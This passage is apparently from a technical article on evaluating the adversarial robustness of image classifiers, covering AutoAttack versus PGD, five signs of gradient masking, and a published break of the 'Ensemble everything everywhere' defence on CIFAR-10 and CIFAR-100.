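In ℓ∞, the max-margin network's robust accuracy is 5.4 points higher than the PGD network's under the cross-entropy attack but 2.6 points lower under AutoAttack, so testing only with cross-entropy would have led to choosing the wrong network. In ℓ2, the choice of attack hardly matters, and the PGD network has higher clean and robust accuracy. These published networks differ in more than their adversaries, so the gaps between them don't measure the effect of the adversary alone.

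AutoAttack is still the usual test in 2026. The RobustBench leaderboard ranks networks by it, and Scionis and colleagues call it the de facto standard. Their own attack ensembles do better over whole curves of accuracy against perturbation radius, matching or beating AutoAttack on 12 of 13 new networks in ℓ2 and 10 of 13 in ℓ∞. Part of that lead may come from how they measured it, since they estimated AutoAttack's curve by interpolating linearly between ten radii. At the standard radius, their largest ensemble lowered ℓ2 accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack did, but lowered ℓ∞ accuracy by 0.2 points less.

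It makes sense to report AutoAttack results at the standard radius, so that others can compare, and to add curves from minimum-norm attacks. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* recommends running PGD with cycle detection first, so that the slower attacks need to run only on the images the model still classifies correctly.

### Signs of gradient masking

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one machine learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking, in which useless gradients make a network look robust. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. PGD training was one of the two that showed no masking. They list five signs:

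| Sign | Why it is suspicious | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats a multi-step one | The longer search is probably stuck at a poor local maximum | Run FGSM and 100-step PGD at the same radius |
| Robust accuracy stays above zero at huge radii | The adversary can replace the whole picture | Raise the ℓ∞ radius to 1, the full pixel range |
| Transferred or gradient-free attacks beat direct ones | An attacker with the weights should do at least as well as one without | Attack a similar network and test the results on this one; run Square Attack |
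| Random perturbations succeed where gradients fail | A working gradient search should have found them | Draw 100,000 random points in the ball around each surviving image |
| A larger radius brings no more successes | The larger ball contains the smaller one | Run a fixed-radius attack at increasing radii |

The last check needs a fixed-radius attack, because a curve from a minimum-norm attack can never rise with the radius, even when the attack works badly. The curve only counts the images whose perturbation distance is above each radius. It can still show the second sign by levelling off above zero when the attack finds no perturbation for some images. Scionis and colleagues warn that their pool contains only gradient-based attacks, so its results can be misleading for a network with masked gradients.

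Gradient masking can arise unintentionally. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found gradients of exactly zero in ordinary networks trained on voting data. On another network, it found that Auto-PGD results did not change steadily with the radius. The networks were so confident that rounding reduced the gradient to zero. A modified logit ratio solved the problem; the standard ratio needs a third logit, which a two-class network doesn't have. *Auto-ART* cites work that traces overestimated robustness in TRADES networks to masking that appears with certain hyperparameters.

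The third sign appears in *Keep It Real* (2025), which tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One held up well against attacks that used gradients computed through the compressor, but its accuracy collapsed under gradient-free attacks and attacks that used a substitute for the compressor's gradient. Catastrophic overfitting is easier to detect, since an ordinary multi-step attack reveals it.

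A network can pass all five checks and still mask its gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel et al., 2022) studied a defence that adds learned random noise to a network's weights during adversarial training. Its designers had reported none of the five signs. On 100 ImageNet classes at 4/255, the noise raised accuracy under ten-step PGD from 50.9% to 60.6%. Averaging each of the attack's gradients over 25 draws of the noise, a technique called expectation over transformation, reduced accuracy to 44.5%, below that of the network without noise, so any network with a random component needs to be tested with averaged gradients.

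### A defence that fell from 62% to 11%

"Ensemble everything everywhere" is a 2024 defence that does not use adversarial training. It gives the network noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, then combines predictions from several layers using a rule called CrossMax. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained it with the official code and attacked 100 test images at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Each row from the fourth onwards adds to the attack in the row above, and accuracies are in %.

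| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Transfer from a copy that averages instead of using CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| More averaging, more steps and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |

The transferred attack, the third sign in the list, caused the largest single drop on CIFAR-10. Another test could have revealed the problem earlier. It retrains the network's last layer to guarantee that every input has a misclassified neighbour within the attack's allowed range, then runs the original attack. A good attack should succeed on every input, but this one succeeded on only 60%.

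The defence had also seemed trustworthy because attacks on it produced changes that looked like the target class. Sinha and colleagues offered similar evidence for their penalty-trained network, whose mistakes looked reasonable to people. Zhang and colleagues' result shows that a network can have this property with very little robustness, so it is weak evidence when comparing models.

Their own first version had a mistake in the other direction, which made the defence look weaker than it was. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured its ℓ∞ limit from the previous stage's output instead of from the clean image, so the perturbations were up to ten times too large. For the corrected PGD attack, they saved the final images and tested them with a separate script that shared no code with the attack. In a comparison of training adversaries, such a script should also measure every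 perturbation from the clean image in each reported norm.
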